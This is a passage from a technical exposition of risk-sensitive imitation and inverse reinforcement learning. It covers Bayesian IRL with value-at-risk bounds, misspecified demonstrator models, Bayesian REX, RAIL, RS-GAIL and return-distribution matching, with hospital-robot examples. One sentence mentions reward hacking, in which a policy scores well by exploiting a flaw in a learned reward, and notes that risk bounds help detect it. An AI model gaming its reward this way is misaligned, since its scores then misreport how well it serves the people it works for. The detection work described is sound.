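This softmax model, also known as Boltzmann rationality, describes a demonstrator who makes large mistakes less often than small ones. The confidence parameter $c$ (many papers write $\beta$) measures how reliable she is. At $c=0$ she acts at random, and as $c$ grows she gets closer to always choosing the best action. If one action is better than another by 0.1, she chooses it 2.7 times as often at $c=10$ and 148 times as often at $c=50$.

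Multiplying these probabilities over all the recorded state-action pairs gives $P(D|R)$, the probability of the demonstrations under a candidate reward function. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

$$P(R|D) \propto P(D|R)\,P(R)$$

The prior $P(R)$ describes what the engineers believed before they saw any demonstrations. Brown and Niekum use a uniform prior, under which all weights are equally probable.

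Nobody can write this posterior down as a formula, but a computer can draw samples from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the possible weights:

1. Start with some weights, work out the best policy and its $Q^*$ values, and compute the probability of the demonstrations.
2. Change the weights slightly and do the same for the new ones.
3. Move to the new weights if they make the demonstrations more probable. If they make them only half as probable, say, move with probability one half and otherwise stay.
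4. Record the current weights and return to step 2.

In the long run, the walk visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability. Brown and Niekum take 10,000 steps and throw away the first 100. Neighbouring samples are nearly identical, so they keep only every 20th of the rest, which leaves 495 reward functions.

The absolute values of the weights must again add up to 1, which fixes the scale of the loss. The walk keeps the sum at 1 by changing two weights at a time, for example from 0.60 and −0.40 to 0.61 and −0.39. Without this rule, $c$ would have no definite meaning, because the softmax contains only the product of $c$ and $Q^*$, and doubling every weight would have the same effect as doubling $c$.

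For each sampled reward function $R_i$, the computer then calculates the policy loss, $V^*_{R_i} - V^{\pi}_{R_i}$, of the policy the hospital wants to judge. The first term is the return of the best policy under $R_i$, which the computer already calculated during the walk. The second is $w_i^{\top}\mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the expected discounted number of times the policy encounters each feature. The engineers compute $\mu(\pi)$ once per policy, so they can use the same walk to judge the factory policy, a cloned one and any others. Both terms are averages over all the starting positions expected in use, including those the nurse never demonstrated.

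The engineers sort the 495 sampled losses and apply the order-statistic bound, which puts the 95% confidence bound on the 0.95-VaR at about the 478th-smallest loss. The 0.95 is a probability about the nurse's goal, given her demonstrations. The 95% confidence covers only the error from drawing a finite number of samples, which the engineers can reduce by running the computer longer. It also assumes that the walk has reached every region it should. If two very different goals both explain the demonstrations well and everything between them explains them badly, a walk with steps of 0.01 may stay near one goal, and its samples will look consistent only because they miss the other. Starting several walks from different weights is a way to check for this that takes little extra computation.

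### A red cell of unknown cost

A small example, simplified from one of Brown and Niekum's tasks, shows how much the choice of measure matters. A robot can take a short route that crosses one red cell of unknown cost $r$, or a detour whose extra steps cost 3. The short route is best if $r$ is below 3 and the detour if it is above. The policy loss is therefore $\max(0, r-3)$ for the short route and $\max(0, 3-r)$ for the detour. Suppose the walk has produced ten equally likely samples of $r$:

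| Cost $r$ of the red cell | Number of samples | Loss of short route | Loss of detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 8 | 0 |

The measures disagree about which route is better:

| Measure | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.9-VaR | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9-CVaR | 8 | 2 |
| 0.95-VaR | 8 | 2 |

An engineer who uses the mean or the 0.9-VaR will send the robot across the red cell, while one who uses the 0.9-CVaR or the 0.95-VaR will choose the detour. They disagree only because the cell costs 11 in one of the samples. Ten samples are far too few for a confidence bound, but even thousands would not resolve the disagreement if the cell still cost 11 in about a tenth of them.

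Suppose the demonstrator faces the same choice and takes the detour. With $c=1$, the softmax model gives this a probability of 12% if $r=1$, 73% if $r=4$, 99.97% if $r=11$ and practically 100% if $r=1{,}000$. Her choice is good evidence that the cell's cost is not low, but it hardly distinguishes a cost of 11 from a cost of 1,000.

A nurse who never lets a patient's head fall back provides almost no information about how bad it would be, so the upper end of the posterior comes mainly from the prior. If the engineers' prior had led to a sampled value of 1,000 instead of 11, the 0.95-VaR of the short route would be 997 instead of 8, while its 0.9-VaR would still be 1. The normalisation in Brown and Niekum's model limits how bad any single feature can be, and they left the effect of other priors to future work. The hospital would do better to ask the nurse directly how serious a hazard is if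 every competent demonstrator avoids it.

### Experiments in grid worlds and simulated traffic

Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random grid worlds of 9 by 9 cells. Each cell had one of eight kinds of terrain, whose weights the learner did not know. A move went in the chosen direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise. An artificial demonstrator acted optimally for 100 steps per demonstration, and the method used $c=100$. The policy under test came from the Projection algorithm of Abbeel and Ng, which tries to match the demonstrator's average feature counts. For comparison, they also computed the guarantee that Syed and Schapire published in 2008 for the same algorithm.

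| Demonstrations | 0.95-VaR bound | 0.99-VaR bound | Older guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 142.6 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 63.8 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 47.5 |

The older guarantee would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach the 0.94 that the VaR bound achieved with one. With one demonstration, it gives a bound of 142.6. Guarantees this loose are uninformative at these sample sizes, because no policy can lose more than 10. Each cell has one kind of terrain and the absolute weights add up to 1, so the rewards of two cells differ by at most 1, and the discount factor of 0.9 limits the total loss to 10. (The formula printed in the paper's appendix gives a bound of about 102 for one demonstration and requires about 11,800 demonstrations to reach 0.94, but the guarantee is still uninformative.) The comparison is a little unfair because the older guarantee holds for any weights and needs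 neither a prior nor a softmax model.

The true loss was below the 0.95-VaR bound in 98% of cases on average, and always below the 0.99-VaR bound. But the experimenters drew the true weights from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior, and the demonstrator behaved almost exactly as the model assumed. Under those conditions, a correctly computed 0.95-VaR for a policy learned from the demonstrations must cover the true loss at least 95% of the time. The result confirms that the computation works, but it provides no evidence that the assumptions fit a nurse.

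In a second, harder test, Brown and Niekum took the best policy for the true weights and replaced its action with a wrong one in up to 64 of the 81 cells. After one demonstration, the bounds failed more often as the number of wrong actions increased, except for the very conservative 0.99-VaR bound. After nine demonstrations, the bounds still held in more than 95% of cases, even for the policy with the most wrong actions. The failures after one demonstration make sense because Brown and Niekum used the true weights to design policies that would do badly, so these policies were worse than the posterior would suggest. Nobody will have deliberately chosen a factory policy to do badly for a particular patient, though it might still be unsuitable.

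The driving experiment described earlier, in which the VaR bound ranked three cars correctly and the worst-case bound did not, did not rely on a true reward function. The worst-case bound solves

$$\max_{\|w\|_1=1} w^{\top}\big(\hat\mu^* - \mu(\pi)\big) = \|\hat\mu^* - \mu(\pi)\|_{\infty}$$

where $\hat\mu^*$ contains the feature counts in the demonstration. The maximum puts all the weight on a single feature, here a lane, because the cars used lanes far more often than they collided.

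Even the VaR ranking depended on which reward features the designers had chosen. The simulated car could detect when it was tailgating, but the features covered only its lane and whether it had collided. If the driver hated tailgating, none of the sampled reward functions could have penalized it, and the safe car's bound of 0.85 would not have accounted for any tailgating it did.

To make figures such as 0.85 easier to interpret, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the policy loss by the loss of a policy that acts at random:

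$$\frac{V^*_R - V^{\pi}_R}{V^*_R - V^{\pi_{\text{rand}}}_R}$$

A normalised loss of 0 then means the policy is optimal, and 1 means it is no better than random. This scale is easier to interpret in a driving game than in a hospital. A robot that lifts patients with random movements would injure nearly all of them, so a policy with a normalised loss of 0.1 could still be unacceptable.

### A demonstrator who does not fit the model

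The most serious objection to the method is that its bound holds only if the features, the prior and the model of the demonstrator are right. Brown and Niekum tested the last assumption with a demonstrator who took the best action 80% of the time and a random action otherwise. At $c=50$, the 0.95-VaR bound was often below the true loss. For $c$ above 1 and up to 10, the bound was rarely too low and was still tighter than the worst-case bound.

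They attribute the failure at $c=50$ to overfitting, because the method treated the demonstrator's mistakes as deliberate. A rough calculation shows why this makes the bound too low. If random actions include the best one, the demonstrator takes the best of four actions 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The softmax model produces these frequencies only if the best action is better than the others by $\ln(17)/c$, which is 0.28 at $c=10$ but only 0.06 at $c=50$. Setting $c$ high assumes that the demonstrator is reliable, so her mistakes imply that the actions differ little in value, and every policy then appears to lose little. The normalisation does not prevent this, because eight weights of about 1/8 each also add up to 1, and they make every route about equally good.

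Brown and Niekum may also have made the problem worse by deleting repeated state-action pairs from the demonstrations, which they did to keep common pairs from dominating. If the demonstrator makes the right move twenty times in some cell and slips once, the right move and the slip count equally after the deletion.

In the red-cell example, a single mistake can remove the tail. Suppose the demonstrator crosses the cell once through inattention. With $c=1$, the probability that the cell costs 11 falls from 10% to 0.005%, and the 0.95-VaR of the short route falls from 8 to 0. With $c=0.1$, the probability falls only to 6%, and the VaR stays at 8. A low $c$ is therefore more cautious, but at $c=0$ the bound depends only on the prior.

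The demonstrations alone are not enough to estimate $c$, because $c$ and the size of the rewards appear in the model only as a product. A careless nurse with strong preferences can therefore behave exactly like a careful nurse with weak ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, cite a more general proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to recover both a person's goal and her way of making decisions from one set of data. Trinh and colleagues suggest measuring how far a demonstrator is from optimal before she starts demonstrating. For instance, a nurse could move the dummy to marked positions, a task with a known goal, while the engineers count how often she departs from the best movement.

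People make mistakes even in easy tasks. Trinh and colleagues asked 11 participants to demonstrate a grid world and a driving game online, for a reward function that the participants either received or designed themselves. On average, 14% of the demonstrations were suboptimal in the grid world and 8% in the driving game. In separate simulations, the share of false approvals, in which the bound wrongly indicated that a policy was good enough, stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. Both of the participants' averages were below that level, but they had only a few possible actions to choose from, so the result may not carry over to physical tasks such as holding a patient.

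### Theoretical results on small modelling errors

The noise in these simulations was random, but human demonstrators also have habits. If a nurse with a sore shoulder always turns patients to the left, the goal inferred under the softmax model will include a preference for the left, and each further demonstration will strengthen that inference. Theorists have asked how wrong the inferred goal can be if the model of the demonstrator is only slightly wrong.

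In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) measure the error in a model of the demonstrator by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the person often takes actions to which the model assigns low probability. They prove that, for any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, a demonstrator can exist who is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and yet leads to a badly wrong reward function, with a squared error in the reward parameters of more than half the largest possible.

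The proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions and nowhere else. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely to exist and prove a more hopeful result for better-behaved ones. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters, $\hat\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the model of it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

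so an improvement in the model lowers the limit on the error. The constant $\kappa$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that if an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it never becomes more attractive again as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation task in which this is false.

They also bound the divergence for particular biases, such as short-sightedness, but these bounds are very loose. Suppose there are four actions, rewards are at most 1, and a person discounts the future at 0.8 while the model assumes 0.9. The formula then gives an upper bound of 40, which a model could satisfy even if it gave a probability of $e^{-40}$ to an action the person always takes.

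Their experiments are more encouraging. In grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, they simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, overestimated their control or were still learning. Small errors in the assumed model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then collected landings from ten people, who tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they reached the pad. The inferred reward improved steadily as the assumed model moved from an optimal pilot towards a clone of these people's behaviour. However, each experiment had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. A nurse's goal has many parts, and a bias that slightly distorts the estimate of one number may cause one part to be mistaken for another.

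Skalse and Abate object to Hong and colleagues' setup because two reward functions can have almost the same parameters and still rank all policies in opposite order, as a very small reward function and its negative do. The setup also assumes that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true in IRL. Skalse and Abate therefore measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently the functions rank policies, with 0 for the same ranking and 1 for the opposite. They prove that an arbitrarily small error in either the assumed discount factor or the assumed physics can lead to a distance of at least 0.5.

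To explain the discount result, suppose every step earns an extra reward of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $s'$ is the next state and $\Phi$ gives each state an arbitrary number. Over a whole run, the extras cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so they do not affect behaviour, and no demonstration can reveal them. But they cancel only if $\gamma$ is the nurse's discount factor, which nobody knows to two decimal places. If the engineers assume 0.91 and hers is 0.90, extras that cancel under their assumption give her 10 units of reward for each later visit to a state where $\Phi = 1{,}000$.

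Brown and Niekum's model largely avoids this problem because its rewards depend only on a few features of the current state and cannot exceed a fixed size. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the reward functions in this way may help, but the true reward function must then be among those allowed, so the features still have to be right.

Another of their theorems concerns small errors in the observed policy, which are unavoidable with a finite number of demonstrations. It matters less for the VaR than it seems to. For example, two reward functions may both be nearly constant, with one slightly favouring the left and the other the right. A softmax demonstrator acts almost randomly under both, so a tiny change in her observed behaviour can change which one is inferred, although they rank policies in opposite order. This is harmless for the policy loss, because no policy can lose much when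 rewards barely differ. It does affect the normalised loss of Trinh and colleagues, which divides one small number by another.

Skalse and Abate report that a wrong $c$ still leads to the right ranking of policies if the demonstrator follows the softmax model and the engineers know her policy exactly. The scale of the inferred rewards absorbs the error. If the true $c$ is 10 and the engineers assume 50, the inferred losses and the VaR are five times too small, but the normalised loss is unaffected. This explains how a wrong $c$ can be harmless in the theorem but important in Brown and Niekum's experiment. Their demonstrator also made high-loss mistakes as often as low-loss ones, which does not fit the softmax model at any single value of $c$. When $c$ is doubtful, the bound is safer for comparing policies than for comparing one policy with a fixed limit.

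Assuming that the demonstrator never makes mistakes would not help. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that this model tolerates no departure from its assumptions, while the softmax model tolerates many. The engineers could also misjudge whether the nurse is teaching. If she is, she may exaggerate a movement to make it clear. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports Milli and Dragan's finding that a learner does worse by wrongly assuming that a person is teaching than by wrongly taking a teacher's actions literally. If the engineers are unsure whether she is teaching, they should therefore interpret her actions literally.

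### Learned features and neural networks

Each step of the random walk requires the solution of a complete planning problem. This takes a moment in a grid world, but learning to play a single video game can take hours or days. At one hour per step, 10,000 steps would take more than a year. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoid planning by asking a different question about the demonstrations. In their method, Bayesian REX, someone compares pairs of trajectories and indicates which is better. If $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of trajectory $\tau$, the probability of preferring $\tau_j$ to $\tau_i$ is

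$$\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}$$

where $\beta$ expresses confidence in the comparisons. This formula contains no $Q^*$, so nobody has to find the best policy for each candidate.

The features come from a neural network trained on the recordings in advance. The engineers then freeze every layer except the last, whose weights serve as $w$. They sum the features along each trajectory once, so each step of the walk needs little more than a weighted sum. Bayesian REX drew 100,000 reward functions for an Atari game in five minutes on a laptop, about 200 times as many as Brown and Niekum kept for a grid world.

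Computing the policy loss would require finding the best policy for every sample, which brings back the planning problem. The policy's own return is therefore the natural quantity to bound. Brown, Coleman and colleagues used such bounds to rank policies by risk and to help detect reward hacking, in which a policy scores well by exploiting a flaw in the learned reward.

The faster method needs someone to compare the runs, although software can sometimes generate the comparisons, for example by adding noise to good demonstrations. Learning from the comparisons also requires a model of human judgement, and the survey notes that the results on misspecified demonstrators have similar implications for this kind of feedback. More important for the tail, the posterior covers only the last layer. If the frozen network doesn't represent the colour of a patient's face, none of the 100,000 reward functions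 can take it into account, and they may all give similar values to a policy that lifts a fainting man.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return to ordinary demonstrations and avoid planning by working backwards. Finding $Q^*$ from a reward function is slow, but going from $Q^*$ to the reward takes one line:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

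The neural network therefore represents uncertainty about $Q^*$ directly. For each state-action pair, it outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a code that determines how strongly the pair's value is correlated with the values of other pairs. Training makes the recorded actions probable while keeping the implied rewards close to the prior. The correlations matter because adding the same amount to every $Q^*$ value in a state does not change the demonstrator's choices, so the data cannot determine whether those values are all higher or all lower.

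Bajgar and colleagues applied the method to grid worlds, a lunar lander, highway driving and two Atari games, and describe it as the first Bayesian IRL method to train on raw pixels. They note that an earlier neural method, by Chan and van der Schaar, kept only a single estimate of $Q^*$ and so greatly understated the uncertainty about the reward. A VaR computed from a posterior that understates this uncertainty would tend to be too low, and drawing more samples would not correct it.

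The new method still assumes a softmax demonstrator, and it approximates the posterior with normal distributions, which would fit the red cell poorly. The ten samples of $r$ have a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 2.9. A normal distribution with these values gives the short route a 0.9-VaR of 3.5 and a 0.95-VaR of 4.5, while the true figures are 1 and 8. Bajgar and colleagues mention transformations that allow for skewed distributions, but their standard version does not use them.

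Their posterior is also fitted only to the states in its training data, and demonstrations do not include the states a robot drifts into by mistake. Without data from those states, the uncertainty is least reliable in the unfamiliar positions where a robot is most likely to drop a patient. They therefore recommend adding other trajectories, for example from trial runs of the learned policy, which nobody has to demonstrate or score.

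## Training a policy to have fewer very costly runs

When test runs show that a policy's VaR is too high, engineers can retrain it with an objective that gives the worst runs more weight. This reduces aleatoric risk, but it requires a cost for every training run. If the robot has only demonstrations to learn from, a classifier has to supply that cost. Engineers who can define the cost themselves have more methods to choose from.

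### Adding CVaR to GAIL

GAIL lowers the mean of $\log D$, where a high classifier output $D$ marks a pair as unlike the nurse's. RAIL, the method of Santara and colleagues, also adds up the classifier's verdicts over each run and treats the sum as a trajectory cost:

$$C_D = \sum_t \gamma^t\, c\big(D(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

Here $c$ is an increasing function, such as the logarithm. RAIL then adds the CVaR of this cost, with a weight $\lambda$, to GAIL's objective:

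$$\min_{\pi,\nu}\,\max_{D}\; -H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log(1-D)] + \lambda\Big(\nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(C_D-\nu)^{+}\big]\Big)$$

The last term is the minimisation formula for CVaR, so training adjusts the threshold $\nu$ along with the policy and the classifier. The gradient of the expectation in that term with respect to the policy is

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\nabla \log P(\tau|\pi)\,(C_D-\nu)^{+}\big]$$

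where $P(\tau|\pi)$ is the probability of a run $\tau$ under the policy. Each run above the threshold becomes less probable in proportion to its excess, and runs below the threshold drop out. With 50 runs at the 0.9 level, about five runs remain. If four of them exceed the threshold by 1 and the other by 16, a single run provides 80% of the signal.

RAIL updates the threshold $\nu$ by gradient descent, using the derivative $1 - P(C_D \ge \nu)/(1-\alpha)$, which is zero when exactly a $1-\alpha$ share of runs has a cost of at least $\nu$. Santara and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.9$ and a learning rate of 0.01. With these settings, the derivative lies between −9 and 1, so the threshold can fall by at most 5 over the 500 rounds of training on Hopper. They give no starting value. If the threshold started far above the classifier's costs, no run would exceed it, and RAIL would train exactly as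 GAIL does. It would therefore help to monitor how many runs are above the threshold when implementing RAIL.

The results are for the same five tasks and the same demonstrators as the GAIL measurements reported earlier. VaR and CVaR are again at the 0.9 level, and lower is better:

| Task | VaR, GAIL | VaR, RAIL | CVaR, GAIL | CVaR, RAIL | CVaR, demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 9.6 | 7.3 | 13.3 | 9.4 | 6.3 |
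| Hopper | −1,758 | −3,746 | −1,348 | −3,728 | −2,675 |
| HalfCheetah | −2,688 | −3,150 | −2,221 | −2,946 | −3,357 |
| Walker | −5,314 | −5,404 | −3,359 | −3,940 | −2,311 |
| Humanoid | −2,641 | −9,252 | −1,299 | −4,640 | −4,591 |

RAIL had better VaR and CVaR than GAIL on every task. On Humanoid, GAIL's VaR was 73% worse than the demonstrator's, and RAIL's was 6% worse. RAIL's mean cost fell about as fast during training as GAIL's.

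On Hopper, RAIL has a much better CVaR than the policy it copied. The demonstrator's VaR and CVaR differ by 1,080, while RAIL's differ by only 18. The demonstrator's gap means that at least two of its 50 test runs must have been poor. Chance could explain part of RAIL's advantage, because the demonstrations it learned from may have included no failures. A demonstrator that fails in 4% of runs has a 36% chance of not failing once in 25 demonstrations, the number RAIL received for Hopper.

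These figures, like the GAIL figures, have no measure of spread. Santara and colleagues also chose $\lambda$ separately for each task after a coarse search but used Ho and Ermon's published settings for GAIL, so RAIL had more chances to do well.

The method can help even when the cost distribution has no heavy tail, as it did on Reacher. If costs follow a normal distribution, the 0.9-CVaR is the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations, so lowering it lowers the mean, the standard deviation or both.

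RAIL learns from its own bad runs, so it still has to make mistakes during training. Santara and colleagues suggest training in a simulator from real demonstrations, but they did not test this.

### Requiring no more risk than the demonstrator's

RS-GAIL, or risk-sensitive GAIL, is the method that Lacotte and colleagues built on the requirement that the robot's CVaR be no worse than the demonstrator's. They turn this constraint into a penalty. For a candidate cost function $f$, the quantity to minimise is

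$$\mathbb{E}[C_f^{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[C_f^{\pi_E}] + \lambda\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_f^{\pi}) - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_f^{\pi_E})\big)$$

and training looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable $f$. In theory, $\lambda$ rises until the policy meets the constraint. In practice, Lacotte and colleagues search over a few fixed values. With a fixed $\lambda$, a policy may exceed the demonstrator's CVaR if it makes up for this with a lower mean.

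The penalty gives different scores to the two robots in the earlier cup example, which were equally far from the demonstrator. With $\lambda = 0.5$ at the 0.95 level, the robot that rarely misses, but by 20 centimetres when it does, scores $1 + 0.5\times 20 = 11$, and the robot that always misses by 1 centimetre scores $1 + 0.5\times 1 = 1.5$.

RS-GAIL still works by matching occupancy measures, but it matches sets of them. CVaR, as explained earlier, is the highest mean cost over a range of reweightings of the runs. Each of them changes how often the policy seems to visit each pair of state and action, so one policy has a whole set of reweighted occupancy measures. Lacotte and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant factor, the objective under the least favourable $f$ equals

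$$\sup_{d\,\in\,\mathcal{D}^{\pi}}\;\inf_{d'\in\,\mathcal{D}^{\pi_E}}\;\mathrm{dist}(d,d')$$

where $\mathcal{D}^{\pi}$ and $\mathcal{D}^{\pi_E}$ are the two sets and the distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the Wasserstein distance. However we reweight the robot's runs, some reweighting of the demonstrator's runs has to look nearly the same. If the robot's worst runs contain something that not even the demonstrator's worst runs contain, the distance stays large. In the CartPole experiment below, the weights can range from 0.67 to 1.78.

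Lacotte and colleagues show that RAIL compares the robot's reweighted occupancy measures with the demonstrator's ordinary one, so it doesn't account for the demonstrator's own risk. If a nurse demonstrating the task jolts 4% of her patients, RAIL penalises even a robot that copies her perfectly, because the robot's worst runs are worse than her average run.

Lacotte and colleagues also question one of the gradients printed in the RAIL paper. Adjusting RAIL's classifier requires knowing how the cost of a run changes with the cost of each state-action pair. This gradient should be a list with one entry per pair, the discounted number of times the run visits it. The paper instead prints the sum of the entries, $(1-\gamma^{L})/(1-\gamma)$ for a run of $L$ steps, which depends on the run's length but not on which pairs it visited. Lacotte and colleagues used a corrected gradient when they tested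 RAIL, so their results do not show how the printed version performs.

Their main comparison is on the CartPole task from the earlier GAIL measurements, and each method received 100 of the demonstrator's runs. The table shows averages over ten training runs with 95% confidence intervals, at the 0.7 level:

| CartPole | Demonstrator | GAIL | RAIL | RS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost, last 100 policies | −333 | −296 ± 12 | −315 ± 3 | −319 ± 3 |
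| CVaR, last 100 policies | −294 | −109 ± 36 | −163 ± 19 | −208 ± 17 |
| CVaR, best 10 of those | −294 | −258 ± 8 | −229 ± 32 | −278 ± 8 |

RS-GAIL closed a little over half of GAIL's gap in CVaR and also improved the mean. When Lacotte and colleagues averaged only the best ten policies, RS-GAIL's lead over GAIL shrank from 99 to 20, and RAIL fell behind GAIL. Much of RS-GAIL's benefit on this task therefore comes from producing fewer bad policies late in training. This matters because picking the best policies required the true cost function, which a hospital does not have.

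On Pendulum, none of the methods came close to the demonstrator's CVaR of 401. RS-GAIL had a CVaR of 1,419 over the last 100 policies and 1,175 over the best ten, compared with 1,812 for a policy of random actions. On Hopper and Walker, where the noise affected only the costs, RS-GAIL and RAIL differed by less than 100 in CVaR, with confidence intervals of about 200 on either side.

The version that uses the Wasserstein distance did much worse on CartPole, with a CVaR of −59. Lacotte and colleagues suspect that their networks were too small, since this version has to keep its network weights within narrow limits.

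### Lowering the risk or copying the demonstrator's attitude to it

Santara and colleagues want to reduce tail risk whatever the demonstrator's preferences are, while Lacotte and colleagues treat the demonstrator's risk as an upper limit. These aims can differ greatly, as policies A and B from the first section show. Every run of A has a cost of 10, while B has a cost of 9 in 96% of runs and 30 in the rest.

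When a robot can learn either policy A or policy B and the costs are known, minimising the mean plus $\lambda$ times the CVaR selects A for any $\lambda$ above about 0.01. Minimising the mean with a nurse's CVaR as the upper limit selects B if the nurse works like B, because B meets the limit and has the lower mean. If the nurse works like A, B exceeds the limit and is ruled out.

A demonstrator may accept a risk on purpose, in which case the risk is part of what she is teaching. A driver who merges into short gaps sometimes has to brake hard, and a car that learns to avoid all hard braking may wait at the junction for minutes. But a nurse who drops patients at the end of a long shift has not chosen to do so, and a robot should not copy her. A few dozen recordings would contain one or two drops at most, too few to tell a deliberate risk from fatigue. Using the demonstrator's risk as an upper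 limit is a reasonable compromise for a hospital, though the limit includes any risk that her fatigue adds.

Another approach is to infer the demonstrator's attitude to risk from their choices. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues proposed this in 2017 under the name risk-sensitive IRL. According to Lacotte and colleagues, the 2018 version by Singh and colleagues infers both a cost function and a coherent risk measure, and the robot then optimises the two together.

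The inference uses the fact that a coherent risk measure is the highest mean cost over some set of reweightings of the outcome probabilities, called the risk envelope. Each choice the demonstrator makes narrows down this set. If a reweighting raises the probability of B's accident from 4% to $q$, B has a mean cost of $9 + 21q$. If she prefers A, with its certain cost of 10, her largest $q$ must be at least 4.8%. If she also prefers B to a certain cost of 15, her largest $q$ is at most 28.6%. Both choices are consistent with minimising CVaR at any level between 0.16 and 0.86.

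Santara and colleagues report that Majumdar and colleagues approximate the envelope from outside, which is the cautious option. In this example, the robot would assume 28.6%, the highest value her choices have not ruled out, so it would be at least as careful as she is.

The example assumes that a drop costs 30, but a nurse with no aversion to risk would make the same two choices if she put the cost anywhere between 34 and 159. Observing more choices would not distinguish the two explanations as long as accidents are rare. A person who minimises CVaR multiplies the probability of a rare accident by $1/(1-\alpha)$, and a person who minimises the mean would behave the same way if she multiplied the extra cost of the accident by that factor. Their behaviour differs only once the probability exceeds $1-\alpha$, because the person who minimises CVaR then acts as though the accident were certain.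 To tell whether a nurse is averse to risk, engineers would therefore need to know what she does when drops are common, or ask her how bad a drop is.

### Matching the whole distribution of costs

A limit on CVaR at one level leaves the rest of the distribution largely unconstrained. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, criticise RAIL and RS-GAIL for this and propose matching the demonstrator's whole distribution of returns. They measure the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance between distributions of total return, rather than between occupancy measures. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the means differ by at most $\varepsilon$ and the CVaRs by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\alpha)$.

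That is still a factor of 20 at the 0.95 level. Both robots that misplace the cup are at a distance of 1 from the demonstrator by this measure too, so approximately matching the whole distribution limits the tail no better than matching occupancy measures equally closely. An approximate match does not bound the VaR at all. If one policy has a cost of 30 in 4.9% of runs and another has it in 5.1%, and both have a cost of 9 otherwise, they are only 0.042 apart, but their 0.95-VaRs are 9 and 30.

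The measure also counts any difference from the demonstrator as an error. If the nurse works like policy B, a robot that has a cost of 9 in every run and never drops a patient is at a distance of 0.84 from her, and training would push it towards dropping some patients. Matching the demonstrator's risks makes sense only if those risks are deliberate.

Lazzati and Metelli's more useful contribution is a policy with memory, whose actions depend on the state, the step and the reward collected so far. A robot that copies the nurse who shifts her grip once per lift would then avoid a second shift, because the first changed the reward it had collected. They prove that for any demonstrator, however much the demonstrator remembers, some policy of this form has exactly the same distribution of returns. Without this memory, the closest achievable distribution can be at least 0.5 away from the demonstrator's,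 even in a three-step task with rewards between 0 and 1 per step.

To keep the memory small, they round each reward to a multiple of $\theta$, which adds at most $H\theta$ to the distance in a task of $H$ steps. They then offer two algorithms for a known reward function:

- RS-BC counts which actions the demonstrator took in each state, at each step and after each rounded total. It needs no model of how the world responds.
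- RS-KT estimates the demonstrator's distribution of returns from the recordings and uses a model of the world to compute the policy whose distribution is closest. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

The number of demonstrations needed to guarantee a distance of $\varepsilon$ grows with $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ for RS-KT, regardless of the number of states. For RS-BC, it grows with $H^6/\varepsilon^3$ and the number of states. For 100 steps and a distance of 1, these factors are 10,000 and $10^{12}$. These are worst-case guarantees, but they show how much a model of the world can reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

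Lazzati and Metelli tested the algorithms on 50 random tasks with two states, two actions and five steps, whose demonstrators had memory. The table gives the average distance from the demonstrator's distribution. MIMIC-MD is an older imitation method that also uses a model of the world:

| Demonstrations | RS-BC | RS-KT | Behavioural cloning | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.081 | 0.095 | 0.099 | 0.127 |
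| 300 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.072 | 0.074 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.068 | 0.068 |

The policies without memory stopped improving at about 0.07. When the demonstrators had no memory either, ordinary cloning was the best of the four. With 300 states, RS-BC was no better after 10,000 demonstrations than after 20, because most combinations of state and running total rarely occurred. Lazzati and Metelli did not run RS-KT on these larger tasks and checked only its estimate of the demonstrator's distribution, whose error fell from 0.169 to 0.008.

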